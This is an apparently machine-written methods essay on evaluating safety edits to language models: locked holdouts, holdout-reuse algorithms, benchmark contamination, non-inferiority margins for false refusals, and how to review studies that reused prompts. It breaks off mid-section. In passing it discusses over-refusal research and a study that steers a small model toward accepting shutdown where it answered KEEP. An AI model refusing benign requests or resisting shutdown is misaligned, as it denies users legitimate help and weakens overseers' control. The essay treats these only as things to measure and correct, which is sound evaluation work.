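In the invented example, the team's best edit gained 11 points on the 100 prompts used to choose it. The team has also locked away 200 prompts from the same source. Before opening them, it writes down how it will act on the result. If the whole 95% interval for the gain is above zero, it will report a confirmed gain and release the edit. If the interval includes zero, it will report the estimate as unconfirmed and keep the old model. If the whole interval is below zero, it will report a loss. The plan also limits extra false refusals, and that limit needs its own margin and test.

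On the 200 locked prompts, the edited model newly refuses 16 and newly answers 8. The gain is

(16 − 8)/200 = 0.04,

or 4 points, and its standard error is

√(24 − 8²/200)/200 ≈ 0.024.

The 95% interval of −0.8 to 8.8 points excludes 11 points. It also includes zero, so the gain is unconfirmed under the team's own rule.

| Invented example | Selection prompts | Locked holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 200 |
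| Newly refused | 13 (13%) | 16 (8%) |
| Newly answered | 2 (2%) | 8 (4%) |
| Gain (points) | 11 | 4 |
| Usual 95% interval (points) | 3.7 to 18.3 | −0.8 to 8.8 |

Both kinds of luck have faded. The edit fixes a smaller share of the prompts than before and spoils a larger share.

A modest real gain is still quite possible after this result, but the original claim of 11 points now looks much too high. With 200 prompts and 12% of them discordant, an edit with a true gain of 4 points would pass the team's test only about 37% of the time, while one with a true gain of 7.5 points would pass about 87% of the time.

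The team should report 4 points as its result and describe the 11 as a selection score. Combining the two sets would make the gain look confirmed, but only by putting the inflated selection score back into the estimate. Across all 300 prompts, the edit newly refuses 29 and newly answers 10, for a gain of 6.3 points with an interval from 2.3 to 10.4.

Lazaridis and colleagues saw a similar result with a real edit. They reversed the effect of a single neuron in a small Gemma model, which eliminated all 13 repetition loops in the 128 replies used to choose the edit. On 96 replies to held-out prompts, loops fell only from 6 to 4. The edit fixed five of the six but caused three new ones, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.727). The selection had favoured an edit that caused no new loops on the original prompts.

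Selection may not be the only reason for the weaker result, because the unedited model also looped less often on the held-out prompts (6%) than on the originals (10%). Not every edit failed, and across the four models in the study, the main edits reduced held-out loops from 46 to 12 in 384 replies. But every loop occurred on the four of six held-out prompts that reworded the originals, so the holdout provides little evidence about other kinds of request.

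### What an opening uses up

The hypothetical team now knows how its edit performs on the 200 locked prompts. If it adjusts the edit's strength and scores the new version on the same prompts, it will be using the holdout to choose an edit. It would be worse to read the eight newly answered prompts and train the model to refuse them.

Testing the second-best candidate on the holdout because the best one failed is also a form of selection. If the team tested up to five useless, independent edits and stopped at the first success, its chance of a false confirmation would rise from 2.5% for a single edit to about 12%. With up to ten edits, it would rise to about 22%.

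Opening the holdout also uses up its prompts when the edit passes, at least for later edits that build on it. The team will keep the edit partly because it got lucky on those 200 prompts, and the next version's score on them will include some of that luck.

A team needs fresh holdout prompts whenever someone has seen the current holdout's prompts or results and can use them to choose the next edit. It doesn't need fresh prompts to repair a run that crashed before giving a score, or to calculate other outcomes the plan already listed. By the earlier calculation, the new holdout should have about 590 prompts to detect a gain of 4 points. The old 200 can join the selection prompts.

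Fresh prompts are not always worth creating. After the failed test, Sion redesigned the puzzles and found only a very weak signal in development. A new sealed test with about 600 puzzle families would have had roughly a 35% chance of detecting an effect that small, so Sion decided not to build one.

### Two algorithms for limited reuse

Thresholdout and the Ladder let a team reuse a holdout by limiting how much the team learns each time. In both methods, the team can access the locked prompts only through a program.

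Dwork and colleagues introduced Thresholdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The team chooses a threshold, an amount of random noise, and a budget B. For each candidate edit, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the score on the selection prompts and the score on the holdout.
2. It compares the gap between them with the threshold, adding some noise to the comparison.
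3. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the selection score.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the holdout score plus noise and takes one off the budget.
5. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

Suppose the invented team sets the threshold at 4 points. If a candidate gains 5 points on the selection prompts and 4 on the holdout, the team will usually get the answer 5 and learn only that the two scores roughly agree. If the candidate gains 11 and 4 instead, the team will usually get an answer near 4 and use one unit of budget. The team therefore uses its budget mainly to catch scores inflated by luck.

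The noise provides differential privacy, so replacing any single prompt would barely change the probability of any answer. Because the answers hardly depend on individual prompts, the team can't use them to fit an edit to those prompts. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) states the guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within an error τ of the true value, even if the team designs each candidate in response to earlier answers.

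The guarantee requires far more prompts than any safety benchmark has. One condition that is sufficient for it, from the tighter analysis in *The Everlasting Database* (2018), is

n ≥ 768 B ln(4m/β)/τ²,

where n is the size of the holdout and m is the number of questions. For 40 candidates, a budget of 1, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, n is about 2.5 million. Giving each of the 40 candidates its own fresh set of prompts would take only about 59,000 for the same accuracy. Thresholdout becomes worthwhile when the number of questions is huge, because n grows only with its logarithm.

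With 200 prompts, the privacy condition in that analysis would require noise on a scale of 160 percentage points, which would make the answers meaningless. A team could use much less noise, and the program would still reveal less than a list of exact scores, but the proof would no longer apply.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed their algorithm for the leaderboards of machine learning competitions. It protects a narrower quantity, the best score so far. A version for refusal rates works like this:

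1. The program starts with the unedited model's score as the best so far.
2. It scores each new candidate on the holdout.
3. If the candidate beats the best score by more than a fixed step, the program rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of the step and announces it.
4. Otherwise, it announces the old best score again.

Suppose the step is 4 points and the unedited model scores 80%. If a candidate scores 82.5%, the program still reports 80. If the next scores 85%, it beats 80 by more than 4 points, so the program reports 84. If a third scores 87%, the program reports 84 again. The team can't follow small, lucky improvements because the program never shows them.

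The Ladder guarantees that the announced score stays close to the true score of the best candidate so far, but it doesn't give accurate scores for the other candidates. Blum and Hardt report that the Ladder resisted practical attacks and worked well on real submissions to a Kaggle competition.

The guarantee is again weak for small sets. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that, ignoring constants and logarithms, keeping the error within ε takes about M/ε³ examples, where M is the number of submitting accounts. For one account and an error of 5 points, that is 8,000 prompts. With 200 prompts, the error could be about 17 points. If five members of a team submit separately and share what they learn, they need five times as many prompts.

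Russo and Zou's limit leads to a similar conclusion. With a step of 4 points and a starting score of 80%, the announced score can rise at most four times, but 40 submissions could still produce about 260,000 different sequences of announcements. With 200 prompts, 12% of them discordant, the limit on optimism is then about 12 points.

For a few hundred prompts, it makes more sense for the custodian to report only "pass" or "fail" against a threshold set in advance, and for the team to stop at the first pass. Five attempts then have only six possible outcomes, and the same limit is about 4.6 points. That is still more than the 4-point gain in the example, so the reported score should come from a single test on fresh prompts if the team can obtain them.

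### Published prompts and the cost of secrecy

A holdout can also leak through the model's training data. Developers train language models on web text, which includes public prompt sets and papers that quote them, so a model may learn to refuse those particular prompts. Young suspected something similar in a guard model but could not prove it.

For a safety edit, memorisation in the original model affects the starting refusal rate more than the measured gain, because the edited and unedited models share the same training. But if the original model already refuses nearly every public prompt, the evaluation can show little improvement. An edit that includes fine-tuning can also introduce new leakage. A team that asks a language model to write training examples may unknowingly get close copies of benchmark prompts, so it should compare those examples with the holdout too.

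Exposure can also lower a score. A model may fail on the published wording of a test but pass on most rewordings. Testing a family of related prompts instead of a single famous one would reveal this.

Some benchmarks include a canary string, a long random code that lets developers find the files and exclude them from training data. This works only if developers filter for the string, and it fails when someone copies a prompt without it. Keeping the prompts private is safer, but a team gives them away if it sends them to a hosted model or judge whose provider keeps them. Running the judge on the team's own computers avoids this problem. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used public test cases, but they still told the service that routed their requests not to collect the data.

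When the holdout is secret, outsiders can't check whether the prompts are harmful, whether some are near-duplicates, or whether the judge labelled the replies sensibly. A custodian could also replace an inconvenient prompt without anyone knowing. Publishing a hash of the holdout before it is opened makes such a replacement detectable, as long as the team later shows the file to someone who can check it against the hash.

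The simplest arrangement is to keep the prompts secret until the team opens the holdout, then release them with every reply and label. Once opened, the set can't serve as a holdout for that team's later edits, so the team loses little by releasing it. When harmful prompts or replies are too dangerous to publish, the team can release the labels under anonymous identifiers, with hashes of the withheld files, and let an outside reviewer read a random sample.

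## How to declare and test a non-inferiority margin

A locked holdout of harmful prompts can confirm that an edit makes a model refuse more of them, but a model that refuses every request would get a perfect score. A team therefore also has to protect the outcomes that an edit might damage, called guards, such as the false refusal rate or the score on a mathematics test. Before it sees the data, the team states a non-inferiority margin for each guard, which is the largest worsening it will accept.

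In a non-inferiority test, the team has to show that any harm is smaller than the margin. Finding no harm isn't enough, because a small test misses most harm.

### When a high refusal rate means little

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 benign ones on the same topics. Each model received the requests both in plain text and in a disguise that changes how the text looks. Their main measure is the harm gap, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on benign ones.

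| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: benign refused | Plain: harm gap (points) | Disguised: harmful refused | Disguised: benign refused | Disguised: harm gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

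Under the first disguise, Llama refused benign requests as often as harmful ones, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. Scored on the harmful requests alone, all four models look safe, and Llama looks safest. Under a second disguise, Llama's refusal rates for harmful and benign requests still differed by 18 points, so the difference disappeared completely for only one combination of model and disguise.

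In another part of the study, a published training recipe widened the harm gap on disguised requests from 20 points to 46. Over the same training, the refusal rate on the harmful ones fell from 99% to 94%, a change that could be due to chance. A developer who tracked only that refusal rate would have missed the improvement or thought the model had become slightly worse.

Refusing all disguised text may be sensible, since few ordinary users send any, and the study takes no position on this. But a team should know if its edit makes the model do so. XSTest and OR-Bench wouldn't reveal it, because neither includes disguised prompts. A team that tests disguised harmful prompts should also test benign prompts disguised the same way.

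The harm gap is a useful warning sign, but it shouldn't replace separate limits. Many developers would reject an edit that raises refusals of harmful prompts by 10 points and of benign prompts by 8, even though it widens the gap by 2 points.

### The test

Let d be the true rise in the false refusal rate and M the margin. The usual test starts by assuming that the edit changes nothing. A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the edit is unacceptable:

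- null hypothesis: d ≥ M (the edit is worse by at least the margin)
- alternative: d < M (it is worse by less than the margin, or not worse at all)

The team rejects the null hypothesis only if the upper limit of the 95% interval for d is below M. That limit falls below the true value about 2.5% of the time, so an edit that is worse by M or more has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing the test.

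The method comes from drug trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), uses the same rule. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) apply it to image and text classifiers, with the margin as the largest acceptable drop in accuracy. They label a model that fails the test "inconclusive" because a failure can mean either real harm or too little data.

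Suppose the invented team also locked away 500 benign prompts and set a margin of 3 points before opening them. The edited model newly refuses 14 and newly answers 6. The rise in false refusals is

(14 − 6)/500 = 0.016,

or 1.6 points, and its standard error is

√(20 − 8²/500)/500 ≈ 0.0089.

The 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 3.3 points. The upper limit is above the margin, so the edit fails.

McNemar's test, an ordinary significance test, uses only the discordant prompts. If each of these prompts were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time (p = 0.12), so many papers would report no significant increase in false refusals. That would be true, but the data are also compatible with a rise of more than 3 points.

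Now suppose the team had tested 1,000 benign prompts and found the same proportions, with 28 newly refused and 12 newly answered. The rise is still 1.6 points, but the interval narrows to between 0.4 and 2.8, and the edit passes. McNemar's p is now 0.017, so the increase in false refusals is statistically significant.

| Invented example | 500 benign prompts | 1,000 benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
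| Newly refused | 14 | 28 |
| Newly answered | 6 | 12 |
| Rise in false refusals (points) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 95% interval (points) | −0.1 to 3.3 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| McNemar's p | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| Significant harm? | No | Yes |
| Non-inferior with a 3-point margin? | No | Yes |

The two tests disagree both times because they check for different things. With 1,000 prompts, the team can be fairly sure that the edit causes some extra false refusals, and also fairly sure that it causes fewer than the team said it would accept. FDA's guidance includes the same case, in which a drug is demonstrably worse than the old one but still meets the standard. "Non-inferior" therefore doesn't mean "no worse", and a team should publish the interval along with the verdict.

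### How many benign prompts the test needs

Let q be the share of discordant prompts. If the edit truly changes nothing, the measured rise varies around zero with a standard error of about √(q/n). The edit passes when the measured rise plus 1.96 standard errors is below M. For this to happen 80% of the time, M has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, and solving for n gives

n = (z_α + z_β)² × q / M².

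Here z_α is 1.96 for a 2.5% chance of passing an edit whose harm is exactly at the margin, and z_β is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing a harmless one. With 4% discordant prompts and a 3-point margin,

n = 2.80² × 0.04 / 0.03² ≈ 350.

If the edit truly adds r to the false refusal rate, the formula uses M − r instead of M. A true rise of 1 point requires about 785 prompts, and a rise of 1.6 points requires about 1,600. The invented team's edit could therefore have failed because 500 prompts were too few, even if its effect was acceptable.

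| Margin (points) | 4% discordant, no true rise | 12% discordant, no true rise | 4% discordant, true rise of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,140 | 9,400 | Cannot pass reliably |
| 2 | 785 | 2,350 | 3,140 |
| 3 | 350 | 1,050 | 785 |
| 5 | 125 | 380 | 200 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many prompts. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so with a 3-point margin and 4% discordant prompts, a harmless edit would pass only about two times in three. These figures, like those for the harmful prompts, assume that the prompts are independent.

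In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) show how often an underpowered test can fail. They work for or with the company that sells DETECT-3B-Omni, a detector of artificial voices. They tested whether the detector's accuracy differed by less than 2 points between groups of recordings, with 99% confidence. As a check, they randomly split each of four sets of 2,560 recordings in half. The halves differed only by chance, yet two of the four comparisons failed the test.

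### Why blocking only detected harm is unsafe

Many teams would find it natural to release an edit unless a test shows that it does harm. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare this rule with the non-inferiority test. Let x be the measured change in a score where higher is better, s its standard error, and M the tolerated loss. Three possible rules for releasing a model are:

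- measured change: release if x ≥ −M
- no detected harm: release if x + 1.645s ≥ −M
- non-inferiority: release if x − 1.645s ≥ −M

The study uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 because it tests at the 5% level. The last two rules differ only in a sign, but more noise makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass and the non-inferiority rule harder. A team could therefore pass the no-detected-harm rule by testing on fewer prompts. If an edit newly refuses 3 of 50 benign prompts and newly answers none, false refusals have risen by 6 points, but McNemar's test gives p = 0.25, so the edit still passes the no-detected-harm rule.

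In the main simulation, a new model must be no more than 2 points worse than the old one on each of 32 slices, which are separately scored parts of the evaluation, such as languages or topics, with 512 observations each. Its true performance is 2.2 points worse on one slice and better on all the others. Over 20,000 trials, the model passed the no-detected-harm rule 99.7% of the time, the measured-change rule about 41% of the time, and an exact non-inferiority test 2.6% of the time.

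The 99.7% is so high partly because the simulation used a model that exceeds the tolerated loss by only 0.2 points, which no test of this size could reliably detect. A much worse model would be easier to catch, but the no-detected-harm rule can still release it. In another of the study's calculations, a model loses 20 points when the tolerance is 5, with a standard error of 10 points. The no-detected-harm rule releases this model 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority rule.

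The no-detected-harm rule was also less safe with more slices. With one slice, it released the harmful model 92.7% of the time. With 32, it let more harm through because it corrected for multiple tests, which is normally careful practice. To avoid false alarms, the correction required stronger evidence of harm on each slice. The over-refusal check in Anthropic's study of automated researchers has the same basic weakness, because it rejected a submission only if it was clearly worse.

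Non-inferiority tests can also reject updates that raise average accuracy, as Zhang, Wu and Qian found on real data. They updated small networks that read handwritten digits and required that accuracy on each of the ten digits fall by no more than 3 points. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit. Every proposed update failed the test, even in a second series of runs where further training had raised average accuracy, so the procedure always kept the old network.

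Those runs had almost no chance of success because the study used a bound that assumes nothing about the scores except their range. With 36 images and a 5% level, the bound puts the lower limit about 41 points below the measured change, so an update would have had to improve by 38 points on every digit to pass. An update with no measured change would need about 6,700 images per digit. The invented team's interval is much narrower because it accounts for how few prompts are discordant, but it is an approximation and can be unreliable when only a handful are. The study offers no evidence about language models, and most of it is simulation.

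When an edit fails the test, Zhang, Wu and Qian keep the old model. That default is reasonable for an upgrade but less clearly so for a safety edit, because the old model may answer harmful requests that the edited one refuses. If the edit fixes a serious problem, a team might decide in advance to accept a wider margin on false refusals, or to release the edit to some users while collecting more benign prompts.

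### Careless tests pass more easily

Mistakes in an evaluation usually make it harder to show a gain, but they can make it easier to show non-inferiority, because they can hide a difference between the two models. The FDA warns that in drug trials, poor measurement or patients who don't take their medicine can lead to a false finding of non-inferiority.

A weak judge can also let a safety edit pass when it should fail. Suppose an edit raises false refusals by 4 points, but the judge misses 30% of refusals from both the original and edited models. The measured rise will average 2.8 points, so with enough prompts the edit will pass a test with a 3-point margin. Benign prompts that no model would refuse also hide the harm, since adding 500 of them to a set of 500 halves the measured rise.

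Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. The most direct check is a placebo group, but giving patients a placebo is often unethical when a good treatment exists. Developers can run a similar check without this problem. They can apply the same edit at three or four times its intended strength, which will probably make the model refuse too much, and test the result with the guard. If the guard doesn't detect a difference between this version and the unedited model, a pass for the real edit means very little.

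### Several guards and several candidates

A team that requires an edit to pass all five of its guards can test each guard at a 2.5% error rate, without dividing that rate by five to account for the number of tests. Suppose an edit is truly unacceptable on false refusals and harmless on everything else. It can be released only if it passes the false refusal test, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the other four tests cannot raise that chance. The same argument holds whichever guard the edit truly violates, even if the guards are correlated.

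The edit must also pass a test that the gain in refusals is above zero. Because the edit has to pass every test, adding this one doesn't require dividing the significance level either. The team would need to divide it if they planned to announce success when refusals rose in any one of five categories of harm, because each category would be a separate chance to succeed by luck.

Extra guards don't weaken the protection, but they make it harder for a good edit to pass. If a harmless edit has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guards, it passes all five about a third of the time. For an 80% chance of passing all five, it needs about a 96% chance on each, which raises the required number of benign prompts from 350 to about 600. Correlated guards would need fewer prompts. A team should therefore guard the outcomes it would act on and report the rest as descriptive results.

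Testing several candidates does call for a stricter level. If a team tests 40 unacceptable edits and releases whichever passes, its chance of releasing a bad one could be as high as 64%, as with the 40 useless edits earlier. Testing each edit at 2.5% divided by 40 keeps that chance at or below 2.5%. This widens the interval for each candidate, so the test needs about 740 prompts instead of 350.

Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly beyond the tolerated loss. When they tested each at the 5% level and released any that passed, they released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the level by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. The candidates' noise was independent, so the 97.5% would be lower for edits that differ only slightly in strength.

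The study gives two ways to avoid dividing the significance level among candidates. The team can fix an order in advance, test each candidate at the full level, and stop at the first failure. Or it can choose one candidate on separate data and test only that one, as the invented team did. The second way is simpler and lets the team search as widely as it likes before the test.

Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured a similar effect on real models that choose among listed options and report their confidence. Developers can have software act on such a model's answers only when confidence is above a threshold, and promise a certain accuracy for those answers. When Brom chose the threshold by measured accuracy alone, accuracy fell below the promised level in 147 of 190 evaluations. With Learn then Test, a method that treats each possible threshold as a hypothesis and corrects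 for the search, accuracy met the promised level in all 190.

Brom labels that comparison exploratory, and the 190 evaluations drew their calibration and test data from the same source. On new items, the guarantee failed in two of six cases for the corrected methods, including Learn then Test. Correcting for the search removes the effect of luck, but it can't protect a team whose users send different kinds of prompts from those used in calibration.

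### Where a margin comes from

The FDA's guidance distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole effect of the existing drug compared with a placebo. A new drug whose effect is smaller than the existing drug's by less than M1 still has some effect. M2 is the largest loss of effect that doctors would accept, and it can't be greater than M1.

The guidance illustrates this with reteplase, a heart attack drug that was compared with an older one, streptokinase. Earlier trials suggested that streptokinase reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. FDA took the cautious 2.1 as M1. It then decided that a new drug should preserve at least half of the benefit, which set M2 at 1.05 points. The trial ruled out an increase in deaths of that size, and FDA approved reteplase.

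The choice of one half was a judgment. In its comments on FDA's earlier draft, EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, called the choice of what fraction to preserve "subjective" and argued that meeting M1 should be enough. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, FDA didn't redefine M2 in the final version.

Preserving a fraction of an effect can also allow too much harm. Suppose safety training raised a model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 10% to 80%. A rule that preserves half of this gain would let a later edit lower the rate to 45%. For drugs, the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) likewise says that preserving a fraction doesn't justify a margin unless someone considers what losing the rest would mean for patients.

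False refusals are more like a drug's side effects than a beneficial effect to preserve. FDA's guidance explicitly excludes side effects, but the European draft covers them and calls for a margin based on an acceptable increase in risk. For a safety edit, the equivalent is the number of extra benign requests the developer is willing to let the model refuse.

The size of that number depends on what people ask. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and an edit raises refusals of harmful requests by 4 percentage points. Out of a million requests, the edited model refuses 40 more harmful ones. If the edit also raised refusals of all benign requests by 3 points, the model would refuse about 30,000 more of those. But the benign prompts in a test are usually written to sound alarming. If only one ordinary request in 100 resembles them and the edit doesn't affect the rest, the model would refuse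 only about 300 more benign requests. A developer can then ask whether preventing 40 harmful answers is worth 300 extra false refusals, which depends on how much damage the harmful answers could do.

Recent papers on AI models use margins of a few points and don't always give reasons of this kind. Müller and colleagues note that their 2-point margin is stricter than those of three large drug trials, which allowed 3.5, 8 and 12 points, but the comparison isn't very informative. The 8-point margin, for example, referred to children with pneumonia who needed more antibiotics, which has no bearing on how much a voice detector's accuracy may vary. Brom also uses 2 points for some comparisons. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) decided in advance that a loss of 4.0 points would count as evidence of a failure in an image generator, and they measured a loss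 of 7.6. With a loss that large, the exact threshold hardly matters, but most safety edits will produce results much closer to the threshold.

### Choosing the margin afterwards

The invented team's upper confidence limit on extra false refusals was 3.3 points. The edit fails with a margin of 3 points and passes with a margin of 4. If the team sets the margin after seeing the result, it is choosing whether the edit passes, and the 2.5% error rate no longer applies.

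In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, Patodiya (2026) tested whether code-writing models solved fewer programming tasks at a popular level of compression than in their least compressed version, using 542 tasks and a margin of 3 points. Patodiya discloses that this margin was "chosen after seeing the data" and justifies it by noting that the smallest gain from moving to a larger model at the same compression was 5.2 points.

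The paper also reports that its verdicts stay the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. This is helpful to know, but the range is narrow, and someone who preferred a margin of 2 or 4 points could reach a different conclusion on at least one comparison. Two of the results also depend on the statistical method. After a correction for testing four model sizes, one method gives p = 0.051 for two of the sizes and another gives p = 0.041, so only the second method finds them significant at the usual 5% level.

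The European draft strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, because it is hard to show that the data didn't influence the choice. It also rejects choosing a margin just because a trial of feasible size can meet it. A team with only 100 benign prompts should say that it can't rule out an important rise in false refusals, rather than adopt a 10-point margin because 100 prompts will support one.

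Readers can partly protect themselves if a paper gives the upper limit of the interval, because the edit would have passed with any margin above that limit. Knowing that the limit was 3.3, they can compare it with the rise they would accept, whatever margin the team used. They can't do this if the paper gives only the word "non-inferior" or "no significant change".

### Guards that helped to choose the edit

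A guard that the team used to filter candidates also needs to be measured on locked prompts. Suppose each of 40 candidate edits has a true false-refusal increase of 4 points. The team tests them on 200 benign selection prompts, where each edit changes the refusal outcome on 8% of prompts, and discards every candidate whose measured increase is above 3 points. The standard error is about 2 points, so roughly 12 of the 40 pass by chance. Their measured increase averages 1.7 points, less than half the true increase.

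A non-inferiority test on the same 200 prompts would therefore be too favourable. On new benign prompts of the same kind, the average rise would return to 4 points.

A guard that nobody used to choose the edit, such as a mathematics score, doesn't have this problem. But if a developer glances at a few benign replies and drops a candidate that seems too cautious, the developer has used those prompts for selection. It's usually easier to hold out some prompts for every guard than to prove later that nobody looked at the replies.

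### Small losses over successive edits

A margin allows some harm from each edit, and that harm can add up over many edits. Suppose five edits each truly add 2 points to the false refusal rate, and each passes a test with a 3-point margin against the model just before it. The final model's false refusal rate is 10 points higher than the original's, though every edit passed. Larger test sets don't prevent this, because they make an edit with a true rise of 2 points more likely to pass.

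A developer who keeps choosing edits that raise refusals of harmful prompts is likely to choose ones that raise refusals in general, so the losses from successive edits will tend to add up rather than cancel out.

Zhang, Wu and Qian mention this problem and suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference model, or keeping a cumulative budget for losses. A fixed reference seems better for false refusals because it directly measures what the developer cares about. For instance, the team could allow false refusals to rise by up to 3 points for any single edit and 5 points in total since the original model. The comparison with the original will need more prompts as later models differ more from it. If the discordant share grows from 4% to 12%, the number of prompts needed for a given margin triples.

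Errors in the tests add up over a year of releases, just as they do over several candidates, even if each edit gets fresh prompts. The developer can limit this by deciding in advance how to divide a total error rate among the year's releases. Most teams would find it more practical to recheck the current model against the original on a large new set of prompts once or twice a year.

### Edits that reduce false refusals

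Other edits aim to stop a model from refusing questions it should answer, such as some about medicines or computer security, without making it more willing to help with harmful requests. The false refusal rate must then improve, and the refusal rate on harmful prompts becomes the guard. This guard is at least as important as the guard on false refusals is for edits meant to increase refusal, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on benign prompts.

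Suppose a team tests such an edit on 500 locked harmful prompts. The edited model newly answers 10 and newly refuses 5. The refusal rate falls by 1 point, with a standard error of 0.8, and the upper limit on the fall is 2.5 points. The edit passes with a margin of 3 points and fails with a margin of 2.

A margin that suits false refusals may be too wide here, because one harmful answer can do much more damage than one unnecessary refusal. The average also doesn't show how serious each harm is. In this example, the 5 new refusals might be for rude jokes, while the 10 new answers might include instructions for a weapon. The team should read all 10 new answers and give the most dangerous categories a separate guard that counts only newly answered prompts, so that new refusals can't offset them.

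If the edited model newly answers none of the 100 severe prompts in such a guard, the upper confidence limit on the share it would newly answer is still 3.6%. Bringing this below 1% takes about 370 prompts with no failures. Almost any model will refuse the bluntest requests, so the set should also include prompts that the unedited model only just refuses, because an edit is most likely to make the model answer those.

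A developer may argue that a large improvement in helpfulness justifies a wider margin on harmful prompts. Drug regulators face the same argument. Under FDA's guidance, a larger loss may be justified if the new drug has been shown to have another important advantage. The European draft doesn't allow a team to widen the margin during planning because of an advantage the team only expects. It recommends testing the advantage as a separate outcome and weighing the two results afterwards. That order seems safer for a model too, because until the holdout is opened, the only evidence of greater helpfulness is the score the team used to choose the edit.

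## How to judge a result when the prompts were reused

A reviewer often has only a finished paper or model report that didn't use a locked holdout. The reviewer can still find out what the researchers used each prompt for, estimate how much selection could have raised the score, and ask the researchers to fix the evaluation.

### Five questions to ask

1. Which prompts did the researchers use to fit the edit? Look in the methods under "calibration" or "training data". Prompts used to rank components or compute averages count too.
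2. Which prompts did they use to choose the layer, strength, threshold and stopping point? Look for "best", "optimal", "operating point" or "argmax" in table captions and in the appendix on settings. Then check which prompts that score comes from.
3. Which prompts did they use to choose the judge or to decide which items to exclude? Look in the evaluation appendix and footnotes, and compare the number of prompts in each table with the size of the benchmark.
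4. How many candidates did they try, including unreported ones? Multiply out the listed settings, then look for settings that appear in a table or figure but not in the list. The change history of any released code may show more.
5. Had anyone scored the reporting prompts before the final run? Look for a statement of when the researchers froze the edit, and for earlier work by the same people on the same prompts.

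Some common phrases only seem to answer these questions. "Held out" may mean only that the researchers didn't fit the edit on those prompts. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, correct steering directions that make a model easier to jailbreak. One setting limits how much the correction may weaken a direction's intended effect. They chose it "empirically", as the smallest value that brought safety back close to its original level. A reviewer would need to know which prompts they used to measure safety.

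The fourth question matters even when a paper describes only one edit, because researchers may abandon edits that seem to fail. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. Suppose an edit truly lowers the refusal rate by 3.5 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The edit will still appear to raise the refusal rate about 16% of the time. If researchers publish only in those cases, the published figure will be too high by 5.3 points on average, even though they never compared two edits.

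### Two studies under these questions

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar and colleagues zeroed rows of weights and compared the candidate edits on the same prompts they used to report results. Davaripour (2026) used separate prompts for selection and reporting in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, an attempt to make a small model accept being shut down. In each written scenario, the model chooses between STOP, which accepts the shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running.

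A detector first checks whether a scenario is about shutdown. If it is and the model answers KEEP, the edit adds a direction to the activations, trying up to five strengths. It uses the weakest one that changes the answer to STOP without moving much probability away from the two valid answers. If none works, the answer remains KEEP.

| Question | Eswar and colleagues | Davaripour |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting prompts | 64 matched pairs from the training split, plus ordinary text to find rows worth protecting | Training scenarios, 24 of which gave the direction |
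| Selection prompts | The 500 harmful and 500 benign test prompts that also give the reported rates | 240 training scenarios for the policy; unknown for the layer |
| Judge and exclusions | One classifier, with no account of how they chose it; no exclusions described | No judge needed, since the answer is A or B; no exclusions described |
| Number of candidates | At least 36 for each attribution edit | 160 policies, plus an unknown number in earlier work |
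| Earlier scoring of the reporting prompts | Yes, for every candidate | Unknown |

Answering the second question for the first study requires two passages, because Eswar and colleagues give the selection rule in the main text but define the refusal rate it uses in an appendix. They call the test split held out, but they excluded it only from fitting and used it for selection.

The count of 36 is a minimum because the researchers also tried settings outside the listed grid. For the smallest model, they added two sparsity values on medical and legal prompts because the standard grid gave no eligible version. The appendix also includes results with no protection for the language rows, another setting outside the grid. In one case, they relaxed the cap on false refusals from 10% to 20% and accepted an edit that refused 18.0% of benign prompts. They flag this exception and give the rule behind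 it, but don't say whether they wrote the rule before seeing the scores.

Selection can't explain most of their gains. A refusal rate measured on 500 independent prompts has a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, so with 36 candidates the average optimism is at most

2.2 × √(2 ln 36) ≈ 6 points.

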